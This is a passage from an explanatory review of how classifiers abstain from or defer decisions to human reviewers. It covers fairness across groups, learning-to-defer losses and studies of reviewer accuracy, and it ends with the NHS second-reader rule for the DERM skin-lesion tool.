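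They built a small artificial example to show why. The outcome is the sum of two inputs, each between 0 and 1, plus random noise. For the 90 percent of people in the majority, the variance of the noise is 0.1 times the first input plus 0.15 times the second. For the minority, the effect of the second input is reversed, so the noise shrinks as that input grows. A model that doesn't use group membership learns the weighted average:

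estimated variance = 0.1 × first input + 0.12 × second input + 0.015

Suppose the first input is 0. A minority member whose second input is also 0 has a true variance of 0.15, but the model estimates 0.015 and keeps the case. A minority member whose second input is 1 has no noise at all, but the model estimates a variance of 0.135 and defers the case. The threshold therefore keeps the minority's noisy cases and defers the noiseless ones. The model predicts the average outcome equally well for both groups, so the harm from low data in this example comes from its wrong estimates of uncertainty.

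Shah and colleagues propose a standard called monotonic selective risk, under which no group's error may rise when the system abstains more often. They prove that a model meets this standard if, among people it represents in the same way, the mean and variance of the outcome do not depend on group. The estimated variance then equals the true expected squared error for every group, so dropping the cases with the highest estimated variance must reduce each group's error.

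To approach this condition, the method trains a separate predictor for each group and penalizes the main model when a person's own-group predictor does better than one picked at random. It needs group labels only for training, not for later decisions. On the insurance data, two versions of the method cut the men's error, summed over all coverage levels, by 62 and 31 percent, and the women's error fell as well. On crime rates in American communities, error fell by about 15 percent for communities where at least a fifth of residents were Black. It rose by 12 and 37 percent for the other communities, where it had been much lower to begin with. The insurance test set held only about 200 people and the results varied considerably between runs, so the percentages are rough.

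### Training for equal accuracy first

The theory also suggests a remedy for classifiers, which is to make the model about equally accurate for every group before it starts abstaining. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all examples, so 56 photographs of water birds on land have little effect in a training set of 4,795. Jones and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which minimizes the average training error of the group where that error is highest.

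With group DRO, accuracy for the worst-served groups rose consistently as the models abstained more, at about the same rate as in the neutral comparison, with small shortfalls on the bird and X-ray data. The method probably worked because it evened out the groups' margin distributions as well as their accuracy, although the training objective doesn't require similar margins. It needs training data with group labels, which many organizations don't have.

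Two groups in MultiNLI still lost accuracy at very low coverage. The researchers read the 20 most confident examples from these groups and found that 17 had the wrong label. Some of the confident "errors" in this kind of study may therefore be labelling mistakes.

A newer experiment had a much less encouraging result. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model to flag toxic comments, using the same collection of online comments as Jones and colleagues. With ordinary training, abstaining on 30 percent of comments cut the overall error rate from 5.35 to 0.75 percent. Surana then measured how far error rates for comments mentioning particular identities exceeded the rate for background comments, which mention none:

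| Share of comments the model decides | "White" | Muslim | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.9 points | 9.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Surana concludes that abstention helps background comments far more than comments mentioning identities. The table supports this for the "white" group, whose gap fell by 43 percent while the overall error rate fell by 86 percent. But the gap nearly closed for comments mentioning women or men, the opposite of what happened in most of the earlier tests.

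The remaining errors were often harmless comments that the model rated as very likely to be toxic. It scored "His skin is white like the Clintons" at 91 percent. A platform that automatically removed comments scoring above 90 percent would delete this one without a moderator seeing it, and the commenter would have to appeal. The model's overall calibration looked excellent, with an average error of 1.3 percentage points, but calibration was worse for every identity group than for background comments.

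Under group DRO, abstention stopped working. The model's error rate on the comments it kept rose as it abstained on more. The method had evened out calibration between groups by making it poor for all of them, and the model's confidence no longer showed which answers were likely to be right. Both group DRO and a simpler method that weighted rare groups more heavily gave some harmless comments toxicity scores above 99 percent, which ordinary training had not.

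This complicates the remedy but doesn't refute it, because Jones and colleagues' argument starts from a model that is about equally accurate for every group, and Surana's group DRO model was not. Its gap for comments mentioning "white" people was 20.5 points before any abstention, slightly larger than under ordinary training. Background comments also ended up with 83 percent of the training weight, which left little emphasis on the small groups. Some of those groups were tiny, with only 83 test comments mentioning Jewish people. The experiment does show that a robust training method doesn't guarantee equal accuracy or usable confidence. A developer has to measure both in each group after training, then check how each group's errors change as the threshold rises.

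Changing the threshold may be easier than changing the model. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studied models that return a set of possible answers, which should include the right one 90 percent of the time. When only two answers are possible, a set containing both is in effect an abstention. In one test with a single threshold for all photographs, the sets included the right answer for 89 percent of bird photographs overall but for only 51 percent of photographs of water birds on land.

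Octadion and colleagues compared several training methods on two datasets. The choice of method changed the worst-served group's figure by up to 36 percentage points when all groups shared a threshold, but by at most 2.4 points when each group had its own. With separate thresholds, even ordinary models came fairly close to the target. Retraining could sometimes do about as well. In one test on the bird photographs, the best robust method with a shared threshold reached 85.0 percent, compared with 85.4 percent for an ordinary model with separate thresholds.

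## Training a model to choose between itself and a reviewer

A confidence threshold can send a case to a reviewer who is more likely than the model to be wrong. Learning to defer aims to avoid this by also using the reviewer's past decisions, so the system can estimate how likely the model and the reviewer each are to be wrong about a case and give it to the one less likely to be. Madras and colleagues, who introduced the method, give the example of a skin-cancer model that often misses melanomas without pigment. The model should still decide those cases if the doctor misses these melanomas more often.

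### The combined loss and the best rule

Let r be 1 if the system defers a case and 0 if the model decides it. An error counts as 1 and a correct decision as 0, and c is the cost of a review on the same scale. The loss for the case is:

loss = (1 − r) × model's error + r × (reviewer's error + c)

Training aims for the lowest average loss over all cases. Nobody knows in advance who will be wrong about a case, so the best rule uses probabilities. The system should defer when

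reviewer's chance of error + c < model's chance of error

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the rule in this form for a model that is already trained. It is Chow's rule, except that the fixed penalty d for abstaining becomes the reviewer's chance of error plus c, a sum that varies from case to case. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also allows a weight on the reviewer's errors, for organizations that consider a human mistake more or less serious than a model's.

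Suppose the lender's model errs on 10 percent of group A's applicants and 25 percent of group B's, while the loan officers err on 15 and 30 percent. Assume that reviews cost nothing and that these rates hold for every applicant in each group.

| Rule | Who decides A | A's error rate | Who decides B | B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer if the model's error exceeds 20% | Model | 10% | Officers | 30% |
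| Compare the model with the officers | Model | 10% | Model | 25% |
| Compare, but assume officers do as well on B as on A | Model | 10% | Officers | 30% |

If group B has 1,000 applicants, the threshold causes 50 extra errors, and all 1,000 applicants have to wait for their decisions. The comparing rule avoids this only if the lender knows how the officers perform on group B. In the last row, the lender has no such record and assumes the officers have an error rate of 15 percent. Because that is lower than the model's 25 percent, the rule wrongly sends group B to the officers, as the threshold does.

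A record that includes group B can be just as misleading if the lender pools the two groups. With 10,000 applicants in A and 1,000 in B, the officers' overall error rate is 16.4 percent, still well below 25 percent.

### Why training needs a surrogate loss

The combined loss is hard to minimize directly because it counts whole errors. A small adjustment to the model usually changes no decisions, so the loss stays the same and doesn't show whether the adjustment was in the right direction. Developers instead minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute designed to lead to the same decisions.

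Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived one by treating "defer" as one more answer the model can give. The model divides a total of 1 among all the options, including deferral. For each training case, the loss is:

−log (share of the correct answer) − m × log (share of "defer")

The value m is 1 if the reviewer got the case right and 0 otherwise, so training increases deferral's share only on cases the reviewer got right. When the training loss is at its minimum, each answer's share is proportional to its chance of being correct, and deferral's share is proportional to the reviewer's chance of being correct. The model chooses the option with the largest share.

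Suppose the model gives an applicant from group B a 75 percent chance of one outcome and a 25 percent chance of the other, and an officer has a 70 percent chance of being right. The two outcomes and deferral then get shares of 44, 15 and 41 percent, so the model decides. If the lender's records wrongly put the officer's chance at 85 percent, deferral gets the largest share, 46 percent, and the case goes to the officer.

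The choice of surrogate loss can affect whether a system learns to defer at all. When Mozannar and Sontag adapted Madras and colleagues' loss to sorting photographs into ten categories, the system learned never to defer. The model's training loss kept falling towards zero while the reviewer's loss stayed constant, so training did not favour deferral.

Training the model and the deferral rule together also lets the model specialize. In one set of simulations, the reviewer was very good with one of two groups, and the model was too simple to fit both. The best arrangement was to send that group to the reviewer and fit the model to the other. Mozannar and Sontag achieved this by having the model disregard the correct answers to cases the reviewer had got right. Over 200 trials, accuracy was 6.4 points higher on average than when they trained the model separately and then compared its confidence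 with the reviewer's. But such a model depends on that reviewer. If the reviewer leaves and the replacement lacks the same skill, neither the model nor the replacement will be good at deciding the first group's cases.

### Biased reviewers and the fairness penalty

Madras and colleagues tested their method on patient records and on COMPAS, a set of records on American criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. The reviewers were neural networks with one piece of information that the model lacked.

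In one test, the researchers trained the reviewer to have a large gap in error rates between Black and other defendants, or between patients over and under 70. Learning to defer still gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness than a fixed penalty for abstaining. The system deferred at different rates for the two groups to counteract the reviewer's bias, and adjusted its overall deferral rate.

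Another test made the reviewer unreliable for some people by reversing 30 percent of its decisions about younger defendants, or about men in the patient data. The system then deferred fewer of those cases and more of the others. Although the reviewer was less accurate overall than the model, the best combinations of the two did better than either alone.

The fairness part of the method is a penalty added to the loss:

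penalty = α × ½ × (gap in false positive rates + gap in false negative rates)

The gaps are between the two groups, and α sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. The penalty applies to final decisions, whether the model or the reviewer makes them, so the system can reduce it by changing the model's answers or by changing who decides.

That second option can narrow the gap by making one group worse off without helping the other. In the loan example, assume each error rate applies equally to false refusals and false approvals. Leaving everyone with the model gives error rates of 10 percent for group A and 25 percent for group B, a gap of 15 points. Sending group A to the officers raises A's rate to 15 percent and narrows the gap to 10 points, while B's rate stays the same. If A has ten times as many applicants as B and the loss counts errors, this becomes the preferred arrangement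 once α exceeds about 0.9.

The simulated reviewers also had an unrealistic advantage. The COMPAS reviewer was given data on whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime, which revealed the correct prediction for those who had. The simulation could also supply a reviewer's decision on every training case.

A system can be unfair even when its reviewer has little bias. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a reviewer who was 90 percent accurate both on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. On its own, the model wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, with a gap of 22.6 percentage points. The reviewer's gap was 3 points. When a rule gave each tweet to whichever of them was more confident, the combined system's gap was 44.9 points.

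A model and a reviewer can each treat two groups equally and still produce unequal errors when combined. Suppose a system handles 100 harmless posts in each of two dialects. On its own, the model would wrongly flag 20 in each. The system sends 50 posts in each dialect to a reviewer, who wrongly flags 10 percent of them. In the first dialect, those 50 include all 20 of the model's errors, so the system wrongly flags only 5 posts. In the second, they include none of the model's errors, so the system wrongly flags 25. An audit that checked the model, the reviewer and the deferral rates separately would find no difference between the dialects.

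### Choosing among several reviewers

Most organizations have more than one reviewer, and the reviewers' biases may differ. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, train a second model that gives each reviewer and the classifier a weight for every case. The system then takes a weighted vote. They also built two fairer versions, balanced and minimax. The balanced version counts each group equally in training, whatever its size. The minimax version, like group DRO, concentrates on the worst-served group, so in the loan example, moving group A to worse reviewers would not improve its training objective.

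They tested all three on offensive tweets, first with 20 simulated reviewers, 15 of whom were less accurate on African-American English (AAE). They then recruited 170 online workers to label 1,471 tweets:

| Accuracy | Simulated reviewers, AAE | Simulated reviewers, other tweets | Real workers, AAE | Real workers, other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 96% | 86% | 80% | 76% |
| Weighted vote | 97% | 89% | 83% | 87% |
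| Balanced version | 98% | 92% | 81% | 87% |
| Minimax version | 97% | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The minimax version nearly eliminated the gap with simulated reviewers, but with real workers neither fairness method improved on the ordinary weighted vote. The workers raised accuracy by only 3 points on tweets in African-American English, compared with 11 points on other tweets, so African-American English went from having the higher accuracy to having the lower. The standard errors are 2 to 5 points, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

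One likely reason is that the system had too little data on each worker. Individual accuracy ranged from 38 to 98 percent. Seventy-five workers did better on tweets in African-American English, by 7.1 points on average, and 92 did better on other tweets, by 8.5 points. But each worker labelled only 50 to 100 tweets, or roughly 25 to 50 in each dialect. With samples that small, a worker who was equally good at both dialects would still show an average gap of roughly 7 to 9 points by chance. Much of the apparent bias could therefore be noise, and a system trained on it would route tweets by chance.

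Keswani and colleagues also tried consulting a committee of limited size for each tweet. The committee needed about 60 members to match or beat the classifier alone, which is too many to be practical for moderating tweets. They acknowledge that it is unclear how many past decisions a system needs in order to learn what each reviewer is good at.

### The best rule under a fairness constraint

An organization may want the most accurate system whose gap between groups stays within a fixed limit. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, derived the form of the best rule for this problem. Suppose the limit applies to the difference in approval rates. The system scores three options for each applicant and takes the highest:

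refuse: chance the applicant would default

approve: chance the applicant would repay − t

defer: chance the officer is right − t × chance the officer approves

The adjustment t is positive for the group with more approvals and negative for the other group. The system tunes the size of t until the difference in approval rates is within the limit.

For example, suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have a 60 percent chance of repaying. For either applicant, an officer would have a 58 percent chance of being right and a 30 percent chance of approving the loan. Without a fairness limit, the model approves both. Now suppose t is 0.1 for the group with more approvals and −0.1 for the other. In the first group, the scores are 0.40 for refusing, 0.50 for approving and 0.55 for deferring, so the applicant goes to an officer. In the second group, the scores are 0.40 for refusing, 0.70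 for approving and 0.61 for deferring, so the applicant gets a loan immediately. The system narrows the gap in approvals partly by making one applicant wait for an officer who will probably refuse.

Finding the best fixed rule for choosing between the model and a reviewer can be computationally intractable, even when the only constraint is a limit on the number of reviews. Charusaie and Samadi avoid this problem by letting the system choose at random when options tie, so the model could decide one applicant's case while a reviewer decides an identical one.

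They tested the method on 7,214 COMPAS defendants, using predictions for 1,000 of them by people who had read a description of each case. The method produced smaller gaps between White and other defendants than two earlier methods, including Madras and colleagues', but was not necessarily more accurate when the size of the gap didn't matter.

A second test used ACSIncome, which contains 1.6 million American survey records for predicting income. The dataset had no human predictions, so the researchers simulated a reviewer who was 85 percent accurate for White people and 60 percent accurate for everyone else. The system met its limits on the gaps in error rates on new data, and its accuracy rose as the researchers loosened those limits.

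The scoring rule needs more information about reviewers than the simple comparison does. For each kind of case, the system has to estimate how often the officer says yes as well as how often the officer is right. A simulation can generate as much data as these estimates require, but a lender with few files from group B would struggle to make either one.

### Reviewers whose skill varies by patient or by hour

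Many fairness methods require each person's group label to decide a case, but hospitals may not record it. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) uses group labels only in training. It trains a separate model for each patient group, then trains another to decide from the image alone which of these models to use and whether to involve a clinician. The final answer can combine several opinions.

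On four sets of medical images, this system scored higher than every other method it was compared with. The score rises with accuracy, falls with gaps between groups, and is averaged over different amounts of clinician involvement. On skin images, the system scored 97.2, compared with 93.6 for a fair version of learning to defer.

The clinicians were simulated. They were equally accurate for both groups on three of the four datasets, but on the mammogram dataset they were 92 percent accurate for patients aged 55 or under and 98 percent accurate for older patients. The system's lead over the next-best method on this score was smallest on that dataset, at about 1 point. Zhang and colleagues caution that the simulation, in which clinicians' errors are random, doesn't fully reflect clinical behaviour. A simulated clinician is as likely to err on an easy image as on a hard one, so the results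 provide little evidence about patients whom both models and doctors find difficult.

A reviewer's skill can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop at which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83 percent of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning but only 72 percent in the late morning. Instead of using the reviewer's average chance of being right, the paper's system estimates the current chance from the time and the reviewer's recent results. It keeps more cases for the model when the reviewer is doing badly.

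Mou and colleagues tested this on ordinary photographs, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. The system was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than one that ignored time. On chest X-rays, a measure of how well the system separated patients with and without a finding rose from 0.79 to 0.84 in the main test. The researchers exaggerated the radiologists' drift in that test to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real clinic could be smaller.

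### How much data a small group provides about its reviewers

All of these methods assume that the system can learn how well reviewers handle each kind of case. In the loan example, the lender needs to know whether its officers err on more than 25 percent of group B's cases. Their true rate is 30 percent. If the lender checks only 20 of their group B decisions, there is a 24 percent chance that fewer than 25 percent will be wrong, which would make the officers look better than the model. With 100 decisions the chance is 11 percent, and with 500 it is below 1 percent. Only one applicant in eleven belongs to group B, so a random sample would need about 5,500 files to include 500 group B cases.

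The lender also has to know which of those decisions were right, so it can't use the files of people its officers refused. Even a good estimate may become inaccurate if officers behave differently once the system starts choosing their cases.

Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since human judgments tend to share patterns. Pooling would provide more data on group B, but the data would describe an average reviewer, and Keswani and colleagues' workers varied greatly.

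Another approach is to predict the missing reviewer decisions. Mozannar and Sontag had 50,000 photographs without reviewer labels and 5,000 with them. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when a typical annotator would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the rest. The resulting system was 96.3 percent accurate, compared with 95.1 percent for the method that trains the model separately and compares confidence. But the labelled photographs included about 500 of each kind of object, so no category was short of reviewer data.

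*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) tested much smaller samples, in one case as few as 20 decisions per reviewer, or two for each kind of object. As examples were added, accuracy quickly approached that of a system trained on each reviewer's full record. However, the ten simulated reviewers were always right about some kinds of object and always wrong about the others. Two examples of each kind are enough to identify a reviewer like that, but they provide very little information about an officer who is wrong 30 percent of the time.

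Filling in the record can also repeat the mistake in the loan example. If nearly all the officers' known decisions concern group A, a model trained on them will tend to predict that the officers perform similarly on group B. The lender's reviewer data would then be complete, but the part on group B would be mostly guesswork.

Using the system doesn't necessarily fix this. As Mou and colleagues note, a system gets data on whether a reviewer is right only from the cases it defers, so one that rarely defers can't detect when the reviewer improves. Suppose the officers receive training that cuts their error rate on group B from 30 to 15 percent. Because the comparing rule sends all of B's cases to the model, the system would have no data showing the improvement, and B's applicants would still face a 25 percent error rate.

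Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring cases just to gather feedback. If the lender sent 50 of group B's 1,000 applicants to officers and could later check the outcomes, it would very probably detect an improvement of that size. If the officers had not improved, the test would cause two or three extra errors. Group B's applicants would bear those errors and the wait for review, because the lender knows too little about their group.

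## How well people decide the cases they are sent

Reviewers can do much worse on deferred cases than their record on ordinary cases suggests. A model defers the cases that are difficult for it, and these are often difficult for people too. Knowing that the model abstained can also change a reviewer's judgment.

### Cases that are hard for people too

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied the task of judging whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. On the data the researchers used to set up the system, individual volunteers were right 96 percent of the time and the model 97 percent. The system deferred about 1 percent of pictures. The model was right on 97.8 percent of the pictures it kept, but would have been right on only 57.7 percent of those it deferred.

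The researchers showed 80 of the deferred pictures to 198 people recruited online. Without any information about the model's output, these people were right 58.4 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Accuracy fell from 96 percent partly because of the choice of pictures, since the model had been wrong about half of the 80, and the recruits were not the original volunteers. But people and the model tended to fail on the same pictures. The 58.4 percent breaks down into 66.3 percent on pictures the model had classified correctly and 50.5 percent, about the rate of guessing, on those it had got wrong.

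This overlap is most likely when the input is poor, as with an animal on the horizon. A case that is merely rare in the training data may be easier for a person, unless the available reviewers have also seen few similar cases.

### What reviewers should know about a deferral

Bondi and colleagues also varied what people saw next to each picture: nothing, a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both. People who saw only the deferral message were the most accurate, at 61.9 percent. The researchers think the message led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder.

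Showing people the model's prediction did more harm than good. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9 percent. Even without seeing the prediction, people tended to answer correctly on the pictures the model got right, so correct predictions could improve fewer answers than wrong ones could spoil.

This suggests telling reviewers about the deferral but hiding the model's guess. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti pictures also did better when they knew about the deferral. But Bondi and colleagues doubt the result will hold for every task, and a later experiment with clinicians supports that doubt.

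In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own standard treatment. Every clinician first decided three cases without AI, then six more with it. In those six, one group saw an AI model's scores for all three conditions. For the other group, the system hid the model's wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, and showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

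These were the results for the conditions whose scores the system would hide:

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores prevented almost all of the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues note that for these patients a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unneeded one.

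Before starting, clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have it. They may also have thought more readily of the conditions whose scores were still on the screen. This distraction did not arise in Bondi and colleagues' study, which asked a single question about animals.

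Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The study was too small to test that difference formally, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. If experience explains the difference, training could help. Meanwhile, a model that defers more often on one group of patients could cause that group to miss more treatments, even if clinicians treat everyone alike.

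### When one kind of case fills the queue

Reviewers also respond to the mix of cases they receive. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first measured which cases three deferral methods send to people, then changed the mix to see how this affected people's accuracy.

The first test was detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The rare class made up 3.21 percent of the training images. When the model decided 90 percent of cases and deferred the rest, a plain confidence threshold deferred 48.3 percent of the rare class. A rule comparing the model's and a reviewer's confidence deferred 46 percent, and training the model and the deferral rule together deferred 38.1 percent. If the class is equally rare among new patients, patients in it would be four to six times as likely as others to have their X-rays deferred, but would make up only 12 to 16 percent of the reviewer's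 queue.

On three other datasets, the researchers removed training examples of one class, and its share of the deferred cases grew. For galaxy photographs, two of the methods originally deferred a roughly even mix of smooth galaxies and galaxies with visible structure, such as spiral arms. After the removal, the class with few training examples made up about 90 percent of their deferrals. With the third method, its share rose only from 46 to 67 percent. For hateful and offensive tweets, the share rose from about half to at least 90 percent with every method.

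In the second stage, 226 people each classified 150 deferred galaxy photographs. They were told that a model had passed these images to a person, but not what mix to expect, and they received no feedback. One group saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies. In each of the other two groups, one kind made up 90 percent of the set. All three groups' images came from the same two pools, so the difference between groups wasn't due to one having harder galaxies.

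| Set of deferred images | Smooth galaxies judged correctly | Non-smooth galaxies judged correctly | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the other averages.) People did worst on whichever kind of galaxy was most common in their set. The odds of judging a smooth galaxy correctly were 2.2 times as high in the balanced group as in the group that saw mostly smooth ones. For non-smooth galaxies, the odds were 1.9 times as high in the balanced group as in the group that saw mostly non-smooth ones. Both differences were statistically significant.

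People told the galaxies apart almost as well in the lopsided sets as in the balanced one. With both kinds weighted equally, accuracy was between 72 and 75 percent in every group, and the mix had no significant overall effect. But the mix did change how often people gave each answer. In the set with 10 percent non-smooth galaxies, they called about 43 percent of the images non-smooth, compared with about 33 percent if they had matched the balanced group's accuracy. They seem to have answered as though the set were more evenly mixed than it was, and because most of the images were smooth galaxies, this lowered their overall accuracy by 10 points.

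Pesenti and colleagues propose that this is a "test-taker's effect". Students who find that the answer to many questions in a row is B may start to doubt themselves and switch to another letter. In the lopsided galaxy sets, people who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more often wrong than those who changed after a short run. The balanced group showed no such decline. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory, and some of the pattern would appear even without self-doubt. In a mostly smooth set, a change after a long run of "smooth" is to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong, while a change after a single "non-smooth" is back to "smooth", which is usually right.

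Earlier research on visual search found the opposite error, with airport screeners and readers of mammograms more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. A radiologist who has learned that collapsed lungs are uncommon might miss them, while a newcomer who expects an even mix might see too many. Either way, the deferral rule has changed the reviewer's error rate by changing the mix of cases they see, so their record from before the system started is a poor guide to their accuracy afterward. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but they did not test whether a warning works.

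### Judges and caseworkers who overrule a score

The people in these experiments had no power over anyone, but researchers have also studied how decision-makers in courts and child-welfare offices use their power when they have a risk score. Although these systems show a score for every case instead of deferring only the uncertain ones, the studies provide evidence about human discretion, which has narrowed gaps between groups in some places and widened them in others.

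Since 1976, Kentucky has used a score to assess defendants' risk before trial. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent, after the score became mandatory. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the associated recommendations.

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, could separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the score because Kentucky was already using the score when it introduced them, as the Minneapolis Fed explains. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 50 percent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges could deflect blame by pointing to the recommendation if a released defendant was later arrested for a violent crime. But judges departed from lenient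 recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, so the recommendations widened the racial gap in lenient bail at each level of risk.

Child-welfare workers have used their discretion to catch some of the errors their screening tools make. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a hotline whose staff use a risk-scoring tool to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score on their screen was a wrong estimate of the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the screening tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased and workers reduced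 the bias by overriding its errors.

Workers may still do better with a tool than without one. In a field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025) found that giving child-protection workers a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. This experiment compared workers who had a tool with workers who had none, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared workers using a tool with the tool alone. It is quite possible that workers using a tool are fairer than either workers or the tool alone.

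The Kentucky result is a warning for any fallback that gives people discretion. A judge risks public blame for releasing someone who reoffends, but a needless detention, like a wrongly refused loan, goes unnoticed. An organization that defers cases to people needs to check their overrides of harsh and lenient recommendations separately for each group, because the two kinds of override can have opposite effects on the same group.

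### A second reader for patients with darker skin

The NHS in England has a deferral rule for a low-data group in one of its largest AI deployments. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, assesses close-up photographs of skin lesions from patients whose family doctor has urgently referred them for suspected skin cancer. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the NHS can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the image. If DERM finds a possible cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case.

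In May 2025, NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, recommended DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. One condition was that a health professional should also review the lesions of people with black or brown skin. Under NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, these patients get this "second read" for the whole three years, but hospitals can drop it for other patients once they are confident in how they use the tool.

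The reason is a lack of data on darker skin. According to NICE's account of its committee's discussion, only two DERM studies reported the share of participants with black skin, which was 0 percent in one and 1 percent in the other. Newer data from Skin Analytics, the company behind DERM, showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but the committee considered the numbers too small. Fewer than 0.5 percent of British skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that Skin Analytics had found more than 25,000 cancers by October 2026. If its patients match the national pattern, at most about 125 of those cancers were in these groups.

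A perfect detection record is less reassuring when it is based on few cases. A tool that detects only 80 percent of cancers would still have about an 11 percent chance of finding all of the first ten. In the main population, DERM detected 97 percent of cancers, according to the company's data from NHS services.

DERM also excludes many lesions regardless of the patient's skin colour. Studies excluded 15.6 to 27.4 percent of lesions because, for example, hair covered them or they were on the palms, soles or nails. In NHS services, about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible. People from Black and Asian groups are more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, which carry a higher risk of cancer. These lesions go directly to a dermatologist.

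#### What the second reader adds

Reviewers check only the patients DERM would discharge, so they can keep a patient on the urgent pathway but cannot dismiss a lesion that DERM has flagged. Unlike the loan officers, who replaced the model's decision, even a poor reviewer can't increase the number of missed cancers. At worst, the reviewer catches none of the cancers DERM missed and keeps healthy patients on the urgent pathway.

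Second readers at two NHS trusts, the regional organizations that run hospitals, overturned 40 to 50 percent of the discharges that DERM proposed. NICE's outside assessors estimated that using a second reader could raise the detection rate from 95 to about 98 percent.

In a rough calculation from these figures, about 60 of 1,000 urgently referred patients have skin cancer. With a 95 percent detection rate, DERM would discharge three of them, and a second reader would catch about two of the three. At those two trusts, DERM also cleared 70 to 73 percent of the lesions that were not cancer, which would be about 670 of the 1,000 patients. If second readers overturned 40 to 50 percent of all the discharges, they would bring back roughly 300 people, including about two with cancer.

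Nearly all the discharges that readers overturned must therefore have been correct. The readers may still have been reasonable, since a missed melanoma is more likely to be fatal than an extra assessment. The pattern resembles the galaxy experiment, in which people looking at a set made up mostly of one kind reported far too many of the other, but caution alone could explain it.

The benefit is harder to estimate for patients with darker skin because both the cancer rate among those referred and DERM's accuracy are uncertain. Suppose 10 in 1,000 have cancer. If DERM detects 95 percent of these cancers, it would wrongly discharge one patient in every 2,000. If it detects 80 percent, it would wrongly discharge four in every 2,000. The rule protects against the lower detection rate. If readers overturn DERM's discharges as often as they did at the two trusts, about 300 in every 1,000 of these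 patients would stay on the urgent pathway instead of being discharged, and would wait and worry longer.

#### The company's objection

Skin Analytics told NICE that a third of high-risk skin cancers end up on non-urgent waiting lists, where patients can wait up to 12 months. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups are on these lists more often than White people, which the company attributes to clinicians' lower diagnostic accuracy on darker skin. If so, the NHS is sending the patients the model has least data on to clinicians who may also diagnose them less accurately.

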